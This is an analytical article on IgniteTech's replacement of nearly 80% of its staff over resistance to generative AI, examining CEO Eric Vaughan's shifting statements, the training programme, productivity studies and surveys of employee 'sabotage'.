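# IgniteTech's replacement of about 80% of its staff over AI, and its chief executive's defence of it

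## IgniteTech and what its chief executive said in June 2026

In June 2026 Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, told a business conference that if he could redo his company's move to artificial intelligence, he would begin by replacing staff. IgniteTech had already replaced nearly 80% of its workforce during 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Vaughan said this was because those employees would not take up generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. The company hired new people in their place, so the dispute is about AI mandates rather than automation, in which software takes over the work. It concerns how hard an employer may push staff to use AI tools and what it should do about people who don't.

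The occasion was Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a technology conference that Fortune held in Aspen from June 8 to 10, 2026, to mark the event's 25 years. IgniteTech's press release of June 2, *Eric Vaughan to Join Fortune Brainstorm Tech 2026 Panel* (2026), announced that Vaughan would sit on a breakfast panel on June 10 titled "How to Rebuild Society for an Intelligent Age". The other five speakers came from Grindr, Napster, Yondr, swsh and Aboard. According to the release, Vaughan was the only one of the six who ran an enterprise software business, meaning one that sells to large organisations.

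Stoller (2026), in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*, reported his remarks on June 15 in a Fortune newsletter about the workplace. Stoller places them "at the conference" without naming a session, so he probably made them at the breakfast panel.

In Stoller's account, Vaughan first said that the company had spent a fifth of its payroll, one day a week for a quarter, on getting people to learn AI, and that some still refused. "So we had to replace them," he said, and if he were to do it over again, "I would have started with that first." "That" must mean replacing people, which he would have put ahead of the training. He explained that he did not think "any amount of training or skills or strategy" would fix the problem if a team does not believe in the mission. Stoller contrasted this with the view of China Widener, a vice chair of the consulting firm Deloitte,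 who thinks employees struggle mainly to unlearn habits that used to work.

It is less clear whom he would have replaced at the start. In the sentence as he spoke it, "them" means the people who said outright that they would not do it, so the June remark could be read narrowly, as regret that he did not dismiss those people sooner. On the podcast AI First with Adam and Andy, whose hosts Adam Brotman and Andy Sack help companies adopt AI, Vaughan put this group at less than 20% of the staff, perhaps as low as 10%. He said the rest of those who left had made a half-hearted attempt or had not become good enough.

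The narrow reading is doubtful because Vaughan seems to have dismissed those people early anyway. In the interview that made the case famous, *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he recalled flat refusals "in those early days" and added, "And so we said goodbye to those people." His wish to have started there adds little unless it also covers people who left later, so Stoller's article is probably right to apply the remark to the whole 80%.

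Replacing staff first would have posed a practical problem, because in early 2023 nobody at IgniteTech had yet refused anything, and the company found out who would take up AI largely by offering the training. On the podcast, Vaughan suggested that a chief executive should instead take an inventory of the staff by testing, interviewing or measuring aptitude, to determine "who's with me and who's not". In practice, this would mean assessing staff before replacing them, with much less time for anyone to change their mind.

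### The company and the order of events

IgniteTech describes itself as a business unit of the ESW Capital Group, an Austin investment group that buys software companies. The group's other brands include Aurea, Trilogy, Crossover and DevFactory. IgniteTech has grown largely through acquisitions, in which ESW buys a company and hands it to a unit such as IgniteTech to run. IgniteTech's staff work remotely and, according to the company, come from 130 countries.

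Vaughan also runs GFI Software, which sells to small and medium-sized businesses, and Khoros, which makes software for brands' online communities and social media. All three companies are private and release no figures, so outsiders have only the ranges Vaughan gives. On the podcast he put the combined revenue of IgniteTech and GFI, before the Khoros purchase, at between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and the number of employees "in the hundreds". He told Lichtenberg that IgniteTech had replaced hundreds of people and declined to be more exact. The figure of nearly 80% is somewhat better supported because Fortune reviewed headcount figures, though these presumably came from the company too.

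Fortune published Lichtenberg's interview on August 17, 2025, and republished it under the same headline on January 11, 2026 (Lichtenberg, *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, 2026). Most later accounts of the case are based on it. The table lists the main events in chronological order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| Early 2023 | Vaughan tells the whole staff, in a meeting he described to Lichtenberg, that everything will now revolve around AI. The company starts paying for AI tools and courses. |
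| 2023 | Training continues, including a quarter of "AI Mondays", when staff may work only on AI projects. |
| 2023 to the first quarter of 2024 | IgniteTech replaces nearly 80% of its staff. |
| End of 2024 | The company has launched two new AI products, according to Lichtenberg. |
| 2025 | IgniteTech buys Khoros. |
| August 17, 2025 | Fortune publishes the interview with Vaughan. |
| Later in 2025 | Vaughan tells AI First with Adam and Andy that he spent too long trying to change minds. |
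| January 11, 2026 | Fortune republishes the interview. |
| April 2026 | IgniteTech launches two AI products, Iris AI and Aurora AI, under the Khoros brand. |
| June 8–10, 2026 | Vaughan speaks at Fortune Brainstorm Tech. |
| June 15, 2026 | Stoller reports that he would have started with replacement. |

IgniteTech bought Khoros no earlier than April 2025, although Lichtenberg mentions the purchase in the same sentence as the company's 2024 results, which makes it look like an event of that year. Vaughan told the podcast, after the Fortune article had appeared, that the purchase was about four months old. According to the June 2026 release, the company launched the two Khoros products in April 2026, less than twelve months after buying the business.

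Vaughan has also given different dates for the replacement. He had told Lichtenberg that it took place in 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but on the podcast he spoke of 2024 as the year when "the changes were really happening". The dates in Lichtenberg's article deserve more trust because they are more specific and Fortune had headcount figures to compare them with. They also imply that training and replacement overlapped, with some people leaving while others were still in training. Stoller's phrase "despite a year of training" suggests instead that the departures followed a full year of training, and Vaughan's June remark about what he would have done first gives the same impression.

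### How Vaughan's position changed

In an August 2025 interview, Vaughan defended the decision but warned other companies against it. Lichtenberg reported that Vaughan would do it again. But when asked about swapping out 80% of a workforce, Vaughan replied, "I do not recommend that at all." He said it had not been the goal and had been extremely difficult. Fortune revised the article in early 2026, but Business Today's *'I do not recommend that at all'* (2025) had already quoted the warning on October 8, 2025.

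In the podcast, which came next, Vaughan was already close to the position he took in June. Sack asked him what the biggest mistake of the transformation was. Vaughan said it was trying to change so many hearts and minds: "A year's too long to try to change minds. I wouldn't do that again." He meant that he wouldn't repeat the year of persuasion, though the second sentence, quoted alone, could be misread as regret about the dismissals. He then partly withdrew the word "mistake", because he had wanted his people to come along, but agreed when Sack asked whether he would shorten the timetable.

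The chief executive's June 2026 remark did not reverse his earlier position. In 2025 he had wanted to spend less time persuading staff, and by 2026 he wanted to start by replacing them. Fortune's one-line summary of Stoller's piece, that the chief executive would "do it sooner next time", is closer to his 2025 position than to what he said in Aspen.

His advice to other executives changed less clearly. Brotman asked what he would tell a chief executive who was ready to begin, and whether that person should follow his lead. Vaughan neither said yes nor repeated the warning he had given Fortune. He advised committing fully from the start, inviting unwilling employees to leave, and paying for AI tools without requiring budget requests. This advice includes much of his method but leaves out replacing about 80% of the staff. He also said of his own staff, "You can't make people believe." His statement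 to Fortune in early 2026 dealt with other subjects. He said that the company was still adding staff, that its monthly meetings now consisted of teams showing what they had built, and that without constant learning "we're toast".

Headlines about Vaughan tend to conflate three claims: that replacing the staff was right for IgniteTech, that he would do it again, and that other companies should copy him. His June remarks directly support only the second. He is the best source on that, though a chief executive risks little by saying what he would do in a situation that won't recur.

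Whether Vaughan was right depends on whether the new staff achieved more than the original staff would have with more time or better training. His wish that he had moved sooner shows that he is convinced he was right, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree, and he offers no results in the passages Stoller quotes.

He also did not tell other companies to replace their people, at least in the words Stoller reports, and he has not publicly taken back "I do not recommend that at all" in any of these accounts. But if no amount of training can fix a team that lacks belief, as he said in June, an executive with such a team would seem to have few options other than the one he advises against. Perhaps he thinks that most companies have fewer resisters than IgniteTech had, or that most could not survive the upheaval. Until he explains, the June remarks are weak evidence that he recommends the method.

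### How far to trust the accounts

On June 18, 2026, IBTimes UK's *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* quoted Vaughan as saying "Would I do it again? Absolutely." during a discussion at Brainstorm Tech, but he may not have said it there. Stoller's report from three days earlier does not contain the words. They appear in *‘Would absolutely do it again’* in People Matters, a human-resources publication, which credits them to Vaughan's earlier interview with Fortune. That article is undated, but a copy from May 2026 exists, so the quotation was in print before the conference. Vaughan could have repeated it in Aspen, but no account from Fortune, which ran the conference, shows that he did.

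Vaughan may not have said the "Absolutely" line to Fortune either. Lichtenberg wrote "Would he do it again?" and "He doesn't hesitate" as the journalist's own prose, just before Vaughan's line about AI being a cultural change and not a tech change. The People Matters article puts the "Absolutely" quotation right beside that same line. It also credits Vaughan with the phrase "mass resistance, even sabotage", which Lichtenberg wrote outside quotation marks. Most likely, somebody turned a reporter's paraphrase into direct speech, although an earlier version of Fortune's article may have contained the sentence. Vaughan plainly would do it again, but the line is not evidence of what he said in June 2026, so "I would have started with that first" is the quotation to use.

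Other retellings changed more than a phrase. Ofonagoro (2026), in *No Regrets*, published two days after Fortune reissued the interview, wrote that Vaughan believed AI had eliminated the need for a large workforce and that he had cut staff to the bare minimum. Lichtenberg's article instead describes a company that replaced people, recruited heavily and was still adding employees in early 2026. On the podcast, Vaughan said IgniteTech's headcount was "marginally the same" as a year before. Someone who read only Ofonagoro's account would think software was doing the work of four-fifths of the company. IBTimes UK reported that the replacement took place over two years, but according to Fortune's figures it happened within one.

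Fortune's headlines added to the confusion by using "laid off" in 2025 and "fired" in 2026. A layoff usually means that the employer no longer needs the job filled, but IgniteTech filled these jobs again. Vaughan told the podcast that Fortune had checked its facts and done a remarkable job, but that the title "made it sound wicked" because it left out the year of investment that came before.

Vaughan also has a commercial interest in the story, because he sells AI software and talks about replacing his workforce in the same settings where he promotes his products. IgniteTech's *The AI Conference San Francisco 2024* (2024) records that he discussed the subject at the Financial Times' Future of AI conference in November 2024, in a session called "From AI Resistance To Renaissance". IgniteTech's *How To Navigate the AI Wave* (2025) combined his reflections on the transformation with promotion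 of two products, MyPersonas and Eloquens AI. According to IgniteTech, he gave a keynote at the Generative AI Expo in February 2026 on the advantages of the company's "AI-DNA culture" and used it to announce a third product, Adminio AI. The company's news page also promotes press coverage of him saying he would still replace the staff if he had the choice again. The release announcing the June panel credited the "AI-DNA culture" for how quickly the company had built Iris AI and Aurora AI.

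Vaughan's account may still be true. A chief executive who had transformed his company would also talk about it, and his remark that he does not recommend the method is hardly a sales pitch. But he now sells the technology, so he has an interest in promoting it, and even the mistake he admits to, being too patient with people who doubted it, fits that interest. The journalists who covered the case had little evidence to test his account against. Lichtenberg set it alongside survey data and outsiders' opinions, and Stoller set it alongside Widener's account, but neither quotes anyone who lost a job at IgniteTech.

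## The training programme and why staff resisted it

Vaughan's defence of the replacement depends on the claim that IgniteTech had done its best to train the people it let go. He told Scheier (2025), in *How Going ‘All In’ on AI Yielded Business Benefits for Software Developer*, that his conscience was clear because "we gave everyone every chance to succeed". That interview appeared in April 2025, four months before Fortune's. Ben's Bites' *How IgniteTech is using AI to change its business* dates from early 2024, when the training was still running and neither Vaughan nor his interviewer knew how it would end. These two interviews describe the programme differently from Fortune's articles in several ways, though nearly all the information comes from Vaughan.

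### From the announcement to AI Mondays

The programme began with a call for the whole remote workforce. Vaughan told Scheier that he put a big red X over the usual agenda and said the meeting was about how generative AI was changing the world. He told Ben's Bites that his second slide was a picture of a gift, by which he meant time, money and support for learning a new skill. He dated the meeting to the second quarter of 2023 in speaking to Ben's Bites, but to the first quarter in speaking to Scheier. He may have confused the announcement with the contest that followed it.

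The contest lasted a month. Every employee posted articles, newsletters, products they had tried and ChatGPT prompts to a group on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each received a paid ChatGPT account and $200 for AI learning tools. The company scored employees' engagement and sorted them into green, yellow and red bands. Top scorers, in green, got $2,500. Red was "the basement", and Vaughan said anyone there would be leaving the company because they had not tried. He later told Lichtenberg he had not wanted to force anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring system whose lowest band meant dismissal.

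For the rest of 2023 the company mostly paid people to teach themselves. It reimbursed staff for "pro" versions of AI tools and for classes in prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for a chatbot. It also brought in outside speakers to win people over. On AI First with Adam and Andy, Vaughan said the allowance for tools was $1,000 per person, but he told Scheier it was $1,200. In an undated blog post, IgniteTech described a "GenAI Hub" where staff could find training materials and show each other what they had made.

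In December 2023 IgniteTech had everyone assess themselves and hand in examples of their prompts and work. More than half were using very basic methods. Vaughan told Ben's Bites that the company had been asking people to build a house before teaching them what a hammer was. By his account, staff had most of a year of incentives and self-study before anyone taught them the basics systematically.

On "AI Mondays", staff in every department could work only on AI projects. Vaughan banned customer calls and visits, trade shows and budget work that day, except in customer emergencies. The company hired a vice president of generative AI, who had spent a decade on machine learning at the telecoms firm Ericsson, to write a curriculum. Staff learned frameworks for writing prompts, such as CO-STAR, in which the user states the context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. In one exercise,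 the members of a group each wrote a prompt for the same task, compared the results and improved the best prompt.

Another exercise was a surprise 75-minute test. Staff could either invent AI features for products they had never heard of, or imagine that IgniteTech had just bought the company behind those products and plan how to restructure its processes. Vaughan was pleased with the answers, and some people had drafted press releases for their features. Exercises like these suit people who produce documents and plans. None of the exercises Vaughan described involved changing an existing program, which is much of an engineer's job at a company that buys mature software.

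AI Mondays took place in the first quarter of 2024, although Lichtenberg describes them right after the meeting of early 2023, which makes them easy to misdate. Vaughan gave Scheier the 2024 date, Ben's Bites reported that the company introduced them "for 2024", and IgniteTech (2024) presented them in a press release of February 8 as something employees "will" do. That month Vaughan gave a conference keynote titled "AI or Bust: The Non-Negotiable Revolution".

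The later date explains why Stoller wrote of a year of training while Vaughan, in the same article, spoke of three months. Vaughan said on the podcast that the whole programme lasted twelve months and that AI Mondays ran for the last three.

Vaughan told Scheier that the replacement began in the second quarter of 2023. That was at least six months before the first AI Monday, which means that many of the people who left never had one.

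### What the programme cost

One day in five is 20% of payroll for as long as the arrangement lasts. A quarter has 13 weeks, so AI Mondays took up 13 of about 260 paid working days in the year:

1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, or 5% of a year's payroll.

Thirteen days of training per person is a lot. For an employee on $100,000 a year, it comes to $5,000 of paid time, plus the allowance of about $1,000. Lichtenberg wrote that IgniteTech dedicated 20% of payroll to the initiative but didn't give a period, so a reader could take this to mean a fifth of the annual wage bill, which is four times the true figure.

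IgniteTech would have paid these wages anyway, so it gave up only the work that staff would otherwise have done on Mondays, and it intended to lose little of that. Vaughan told Ben's Bites that people now had four days to do what they used to do in five, and that this was deliberate, because they could manage it only by relying on AI. To keep up, employees had to do 25% more work on each remaining day. If the tools didn't make that possible, staff had to work harder or leave work undone.

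Vaughan soon regretted the expense. He told Scheier that replacing people who "weren't immediately all-in would have been quicker and less painful" than spending time and money on their attitudes. He said this at least fourteen months before he repeated the position in Aspen, and before Fortune published his warning to other companies.

### What AI could do for programmers

Vaughan had expected the engineers to be the keenest adopters, but he said they were the most resistant and talked about what AI could not do, while people in marketing, sales and finance loved it. On the podcast he recalled engineers telling him that AI "doesn't know the code like I do" and "can't write code like I can". One objection he quoted was from the point of view of someone who had worked on the same code for 15 years. Vaughan answered that AI "completely does" know the code. He told Scheier that AI had learned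 all the programming languages, which made special knowledge of a language obsolete.

That answer misses part of the objection. Besides the programming language, a programmer has to know the particular product, including why a former colleague wrote a module in an odd way, which customer depends on it, and what breaks when someone changes it. ChatGPT could write the common languages well in 2023, but it had not been trained on IgniteTech's private code. The standard version of GPT-4, released that March, could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, while a mature business product can run to millions of lines. The other main tool, GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Both tools sometimes used functions that did not exist, and at the start of 2023 neither could run a large program to check its own work. By the time of AI Mondays, newer models could take in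 a few hundred pages, which was still a small part of a mature product.

Controlled trials from the period show that the tools were already useful, especially for small tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a random half of them with Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, about 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited the tool, because the programmers started from scratch on a small, standard problem with many published solutions.

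*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three experiments on developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The experiments gave Copilot to randomly chosen groups among nearly 4,900 developers. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks a week, though the estimate was imprecise, and less experienced developers gained more. IgniteTech needed almost exactly that much extra output to fit five days' work into four. But it expected this of everyone, including people still learning to write a prompt. The experiments also counted completed tasks without showing that the code was equally good.

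Engineers who refused to use AI in 2023 were thus probably giving up some benefit, but they were right if they said it could not replace knowledge of an old and complicated product. In October 2023 Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published *SWE-bench*, a test made of 2,294 real problems from the records of 12 open-source projects. Models had to change a project's code to fix each problem, and the best one solved just under 2% of them.

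The closest match to Vaughan's objectors is a group of 16 programmers in a later trial, who had worked on their own large projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by the evaluation group METR. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small, and open-source projects often have demanding standards, but these programmers used tools a year newer than anything IgniteTech's staff had on AI Mondays.

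The results changed within a year. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now seemed to need about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed about 4% less. METR considered both figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because many developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks to avoid having to work without AI.

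Since then, coding agents have largely replaced tools that suggest a few lines. An agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail, so the programmer no longer has to feed it fragments. As of late 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In a June 2026 headline from Brainstorm Tech, Fortune quoted the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as not having "written a line of code by hand" in eight months. The head of Claude Code has a commercial reason to say this, but Vaughan had already said on the podcast that none of IgniteTech's programmers typed code any more.

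So the engineers judged the tools of 2023 fairly well, but Vaughan better predicted how the tools would develop. The engineers' mistake about the future would justify dismissing them only if they were never going to change their minds. METR's follow-up is a reason to think they might have. The same programmers whom AI had slowed down in early 2025 were reluctant to work without it a year later. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they had never been firmly against using it, but most of the people who left IgniteTech had not refused outright either.

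Tool quality may also explain the split between departments that surprised Vaughan. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. A marketer in 2023 had a tool that was good at much of the job. Clumsy sentences are also easier to spot and fix than programming errors, which may not show until a customer runs into them.

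### What surveys of "sabotage" measured

Lichtenberg wrote that the training failed because of "mass resistance, even sabotage", and supported this with a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to large businesses. In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 31% of employees said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy, a figure Lichtenberg rounded to one in three. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 executives and 800 employees in the United States in December 2024, at companies with at least 100 staff.

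This sample is a poor guide to IgniteTech. All 800 respondents already used generative AI at work, so the survey left out anyone who refused it altogether. It also left out engineers, because the respondents worked in finance, human resources, law, marketing, sales and customer support.

Writer also defines sabotage much more broadly than the word suggests. The most common forms were entering company information into an unapproved AI tool (27%), using tools the employer did not permit (20%) and not reporting a known AI security leak (16%). Only about one in ten workers refused to use AI tools or their output, refused training, deliberately produced poor work or tampered with performance figures to make AI look bad. Lichtenberg's examples of sabotage all come from these less common forms.

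An employee who pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account may be careless but is hardly resisting AI. In the same survey, 35% of employees said they paid for AI tools themselves because their employer did not provide the ones they wanted. Much of what Writer calls sabotage therefore reflects demand for AI. Writer sells approved AI tools to employers, so it has a commercial interest in calling the use of other tools sabotage.

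Writer repeated the survey between December 17, 2025, and January 25, 2026, with 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the United States, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and the Benelux countries. Again, all the employees were already using generative AI. This time 29% of them admitted to sabotage, including 44% of those in Generation Z. The surveys do not show that resistance is falling, because a drop of two percentage points could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, and the new survey covered more countries.

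In both surveys, the self-described saboteurs gave their reasons. The 2025 question was "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reported four of the answers from the second survey.

| Reason for working against the AI strategy | Writer, 2025 | Writer, 2026 (from Angelo) |
|---|---|---|
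| AI diminishes my value or creativity | 33% | 26% |
| Fear that AI will take my job | 28% | 30% |
| Security problems | 28% | 28% |
| The company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | – |
| AI adds to my workload | 24% | – |
| The company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% |
| AI is biased and unethical | 20% | – |
| I don't like change | 17% | – |

The percentages apply only to people who admitted sabotage, about 250 in the first survey and 350 in the second, so differences of a few points mean little. No single reason was given by more than a third of them. Angelo's headline attributes the sabotage to fear of losing one's job, but 70% of the saboteurs in that survey did not give this reason. Vaughan's explanation, that some people cannot change, comes closest to "I don't like change", which was the least common answer, though people may be reluctant to admit this.

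Culture Amp, which sells software for surveying employees, found a different problem. Kobie (2026) reported in September, in *The most useful thing a leader can do right now*, that the company's survey found workers eager for AI tools but unsure what their employers wanted them to do with the technology. They wanted to know the business goal. This finding also suits Culture Amp's business, since its customers are employers who want to hear from their staff. Still, it describes workers who have nothing against AI but could look like resisters to a manager.

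### Competing explanations

Vaughan attributes the resistance to a lack of belief. "You can't compel people to change, especially if they don't believe," he told Lichtenberg. But a manager can only infer belief from what people say and do, which may have other causes. Other explanations for the resistance draw on Vaughan's descriptions and on evidence from other workplaces.

The most popular explanation for the resistance is fear of losing one's job. Brent Dul, an executive at the staffing company Randstad Canada, told Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, that employees cannot buy into AI because they feel it is designed to replace them. IgniteTech's staff could also lose their jobs for a low score in the contest. People with that kind of fear tend to pretend to comply rather than openly refuse. Nearly one in three Canadian workers admit exaggerating their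 AI skills, according to a 2026 report by the bank TD that Smith cites. Vaughan said that many of his staff "kind of said they tried but they didn't", as frightened people might. But fear doesn't explain why engineers resisted more than marketers, whose work ChatGPT could already do better in 2023.

Frustration with poor tools explains that difference more easily. Kevin Chung, Writer's chief strategy officer, told Lichtenberg that employees were not afraid of the technology but were under great pressure to get it right, and "when you're handed something that doesn't work, you get frustrated". Chung has a commercial interest in this explanation because his company sells AI tools, but trials from the time make it plausible for engineers.

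Frustration is difficult to separate from professional judgement, an engineer's considered view that a tool is not good enough for the job. In *CEO Boasts That He Laid Off 80 Percent of His Staff*, an article in the technology magazine Futurism, Wilkins attributes the resistance to professional judgement, writing that the tech workers understood the limitations of the AI their chief executive was forcing on them. Wilkins had no more access to those workers than Fortune did, and draws the opposite conclusion from Vaughan's own account. The evidence about the tools supports his reading for 2023 and the first months of 2024, but does not support any engineer who thought the tools would never improve.

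Staff could have said the same things out of wounded pride. Vaughan told Scheier that some people "openly rebelled" and saw the change as an affront to their years of experience. In an undated interview for the newsletter of Beck, a well-known software engineer, the programmer Charity Majors explained why engineers who built careers on beautiful, readable code struggle with AI more than anyone else, and why junior developers may have a hidden advantage. The trial by Cui, Demirer and colleagues also found that experienced developers gained less from AI. Somebody with 15 years in the same code could therefore expect less help from it, while also having more status to lose. An engineer who says "it can't write code like I can" may be protecting that status or reporting a fact. A manager could find out which by asking again when a better tool is available.

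The training's unclear purpose probably also contributed to the resistance. Ben's Bites described the training as focusing on mindset over skills, and employees were told to work on AI projects on Mondays, whatever their jobs. Vaughan's reason was that AI threatened the company's existence, which explains the urgency but not how an accountant, for example, should work differently. Other companies have the same difficulty. In Writer's first survey, 89% of executives said their company had an AI strategy, but only 57% of employees did. In the second, 75% of executives admitted that their strategy was more for show than for guidance. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that 66% of frontline employees who regularly use AI get little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saves them.

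Distrust of management is the hardest to assess. Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone trains workforces in AI, told Lichtenberg that the technology industry was like the boy who cried wolf, because it had promised revolutions from NFTs and blockchain that never came. "You can't really blame them," he said of workers who resist. Deloitte (2026) cites a finding by the public relations firm Edelman that trust in employers fell in 2025 for the first time since 2018, but that fall came after the events at IgniteTech, and the finding covers employers in general. IgniteTech's staff had a more specific reason for suspicion, because their company had grown by buying others and its training had them practise restructuring an imaginary acquisition.

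The weakness of the tools is the best-supported of these explanations, because it accounts for both the engineers' reluctance and the marketers' enthusiasm. But it cannot fully explain why IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of its staff if marketing, sales and finance really loved AI. Either most of the workforce was technical, or many people who liked AI lost their jobs because they did not become good enough at it. In the second case, "resistance" would not accurately describe why those people lost their jobs.

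### How often managers would be wrong

These causes call for different responses. Better tools would win over a frustrated engineer, and a clear goal would help a confused accountant, but nothing would help somebody who will never use AI. An employer who dismisses people for resistance has to tell these cases apart. Aram Arslanian, who runs a leadership consultancy in Vancouver, told Smith that companies should divide people who raise objections into "challengers", who ask detailed questions and then act with precision, and "detractors", who cause chaos and probably should not stay. He reckons that a further 60% of any workforce is neutral and takes its cue from what happens around it.

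A made-up example shows how quickly mistakes add up. Suppose a company has 500 employees, of whom 100 will never adopt AI and 400 would do so with time, better tools or clearer instructions. Its managers correctly flag 90 of the first group. They also wrongly flag 30% of the second, or 120 people, because they ask awkward questions, learn slowly or keep quiet on Slack.

| | Managers flag as resisters | Managers do not flag | Total |
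|---|---|---|---|
| Will never adopt AI | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Would adopt AI | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 210 | 290 | 500 |

The managers flag 210 people, 120 of them (57%) by mistake. If the company dismisses everyone on the list, it loses more future adopters than true refusers, even though the managers caught nine in ten refusers. The willing group is four times as large, so a 30% error rate among the willing produces more flags than a 90% success rate among the refusers. Most flags would be correct only if the managers misjudged fewer than 90 of the 400 willing people, or 22.5%. At an error rate of 10%, they would wrongly flag 40 people, who would still make up 31% of the 130 on the list.

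Nobody knows the corresponding figures for IgniteTech, but Vaughan's estimate that 10% to 20% of staff refused outright implies that refusers made up at most a quarter of the departures, and perhaps only an eighth. The company judged the rest on their effort and proficiency, which are harder to assess than outright refusal. Some of them may have been bad at the new work, and replacing them may have made business sense, but that does not mean they would never have adopted AI.

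The company assessed staff in ways that made mistakes more likely. The first contest counted posts to a Slack group, which rewarded visible enthusiasm. The self-assessment came after months in which, Vaughan admitted, many staff had not learned the basics. Engineers were the most likely to voice doubts, and their doubts were the best supported at the time.

The error rate also depends on when managers decide. An aptitude test of the kind Vaughan suggested on the podcast would, in early 2023, have tested people on tools that engineers had good reason to doubt. It would not have distinguished sceptics who would come round in 2025 from those who never would.

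## How about 80% of the staff were replaced

### What the figure counts

The headcount figures that Fortune reviewed support the claim that IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of its staff, but they cannot show why anyone left. Lichtenberg and Stoller both relied on Vaughan for the reason. Stoller wrote that Vaughan laid off roughly 80% of his employees "because they refused to embrace AI", but Vaughan estimated that no more than a fifth of the staff refused outright.

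Vaughan has said that hundreds of people left, and he said on AI First with Adam and Andy that the company had hundreds of staff in 2025. If it had about as many in early 2023, somewhere between 200 and 800 people left.

The percentage also depends on whether it includes new hires who left. If a company with 500 jobs loses 400 people in a year and fills every vacancy, its turnover is 80%. But a company that hires hundreds of people in a hurry will probably lose some of them within months. If 50 of the 400 had joined that year, only 350 of the original 500 employees, or 70%, would have left. Vaughan spoke on the podcast of "80% of our entire team", which suggests that he was counting the original staff. Fortune did not explain how it arrived at its percentage.

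Vaughan dates the replacement from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. That is twelve months at most, which fits Fortune's report that it happened within a year. IBTimes UK's figure of two years may come from counting 2023 and 2024 separately. CXM's *IgniteTech acquires Khoros* reported that IgniteTech became an AI-first company in under ten months, but this may refer to its strategy rather than its staff. At a company of 500, losing 400 people in twelve months would mean about eight departures a week.

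The 400 departures were not necessarily all refusals. People leave every company each year for better pay, for family reasons or to retire. Others at IgniteTech probably resigned because they disliked the new rules or expected to lose their jobs. Managers already replacing most of a department may also take the chance to close a post or hire somebody cheaper. The table divides the 400 departures among these causes. Its numbers are invented, but the 60 refusals (12% of the staff) fall within the range Vaughan gave.

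| Reason for leaving | People | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Refused outright to use AI | 60 | 15% |
| Dismissed for too little effort or skill with AI | 180 | 45% |
| Resigned over the new rules or in fear of dismissal | 60 | 15% |
| Would have left that year anyway | 60 | 15% |
| Lost the job to save money | 40 | 10% |
| Total | 400 | 100% |

In this example, outright refusals account for 15% of the departures. Adding everyone who resigned over the new rules would raise the share to 30%. IgniteTech has published no such breakdown, and Vaughan has not said how many people resigned. On the podcast he attributed every departure to some stage of the AI programme. That can't be quite right, because in a workforce of hundreds some people would have left that year anyway.

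Like Ofonagoro, LatestLY (2025) mistook the episode for automation, reporting that Vaughan had replaced employees with AI. Futurism was right that he had not cut the staff to automate their roles. People took over the jobs, though perhaps fewer than before. Vaughan's remark that headcount was "marginally the same" compares 2025 with a year earlier, when the replacement was already over. No published figure compares the workforce of early 2023 with the one that followed.

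### How the company chose who would leave

Two accounts together show that IgniteTech removed people in three rounds. *The Boss Has a Message*, Ellis's November 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal, is the most detailed newspaper report on the selection and describes how the company scored its staff. Vaughan had already given the order of events on the podcast.

Employees who said they would not use AI were the first to go. Vaughan said they were entitled to refuse, but the company told them they had to leave.

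The next round of cuts followed the self-assessment, which came nine months into the twelve-month programme. The company asked employees which GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) they had written and which language models they could use well, and asked them to share recent chats. According to Ellis, IgniteTech then used ChatGPT to rank the results and, after a human review, cut the lowest scorers. Vaughan said on the podcast that these people "kind of self selected themselves out".

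The remaining staff started AI Mondays knowing that the company had ranked them. Vaughan warned those near the bottom that they were at risk of being "top-graded", meaning that IgniteTech would replace them with somebody who had the right mentality. He said he wanted them to succeed. After AI Mondays the company judged people on aptitude and proficiency, and not everyone passed. AI Mondays filled the first quarter of 2024, so this last round probably continued into the spring, slightly beyond the period Vaughan gave Lichtenberg.

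The ranking was relative, so somebody had to come last even if everyone was competent. It also relied heavily on what employees wrote about themselves. "By their own admission, they're in the basement," Vaughan told Ellis. An employee who admitted to using basic methods could therefore rank below a colleague who exaggerated. The request for recent chats would have limited this, since chats are harder to fake than a list of skills. The human reviewers could also have corrected mistakes, but neither Vaughan nor Ellis explained who the reviewers were or how often they overruled ChatGPT.

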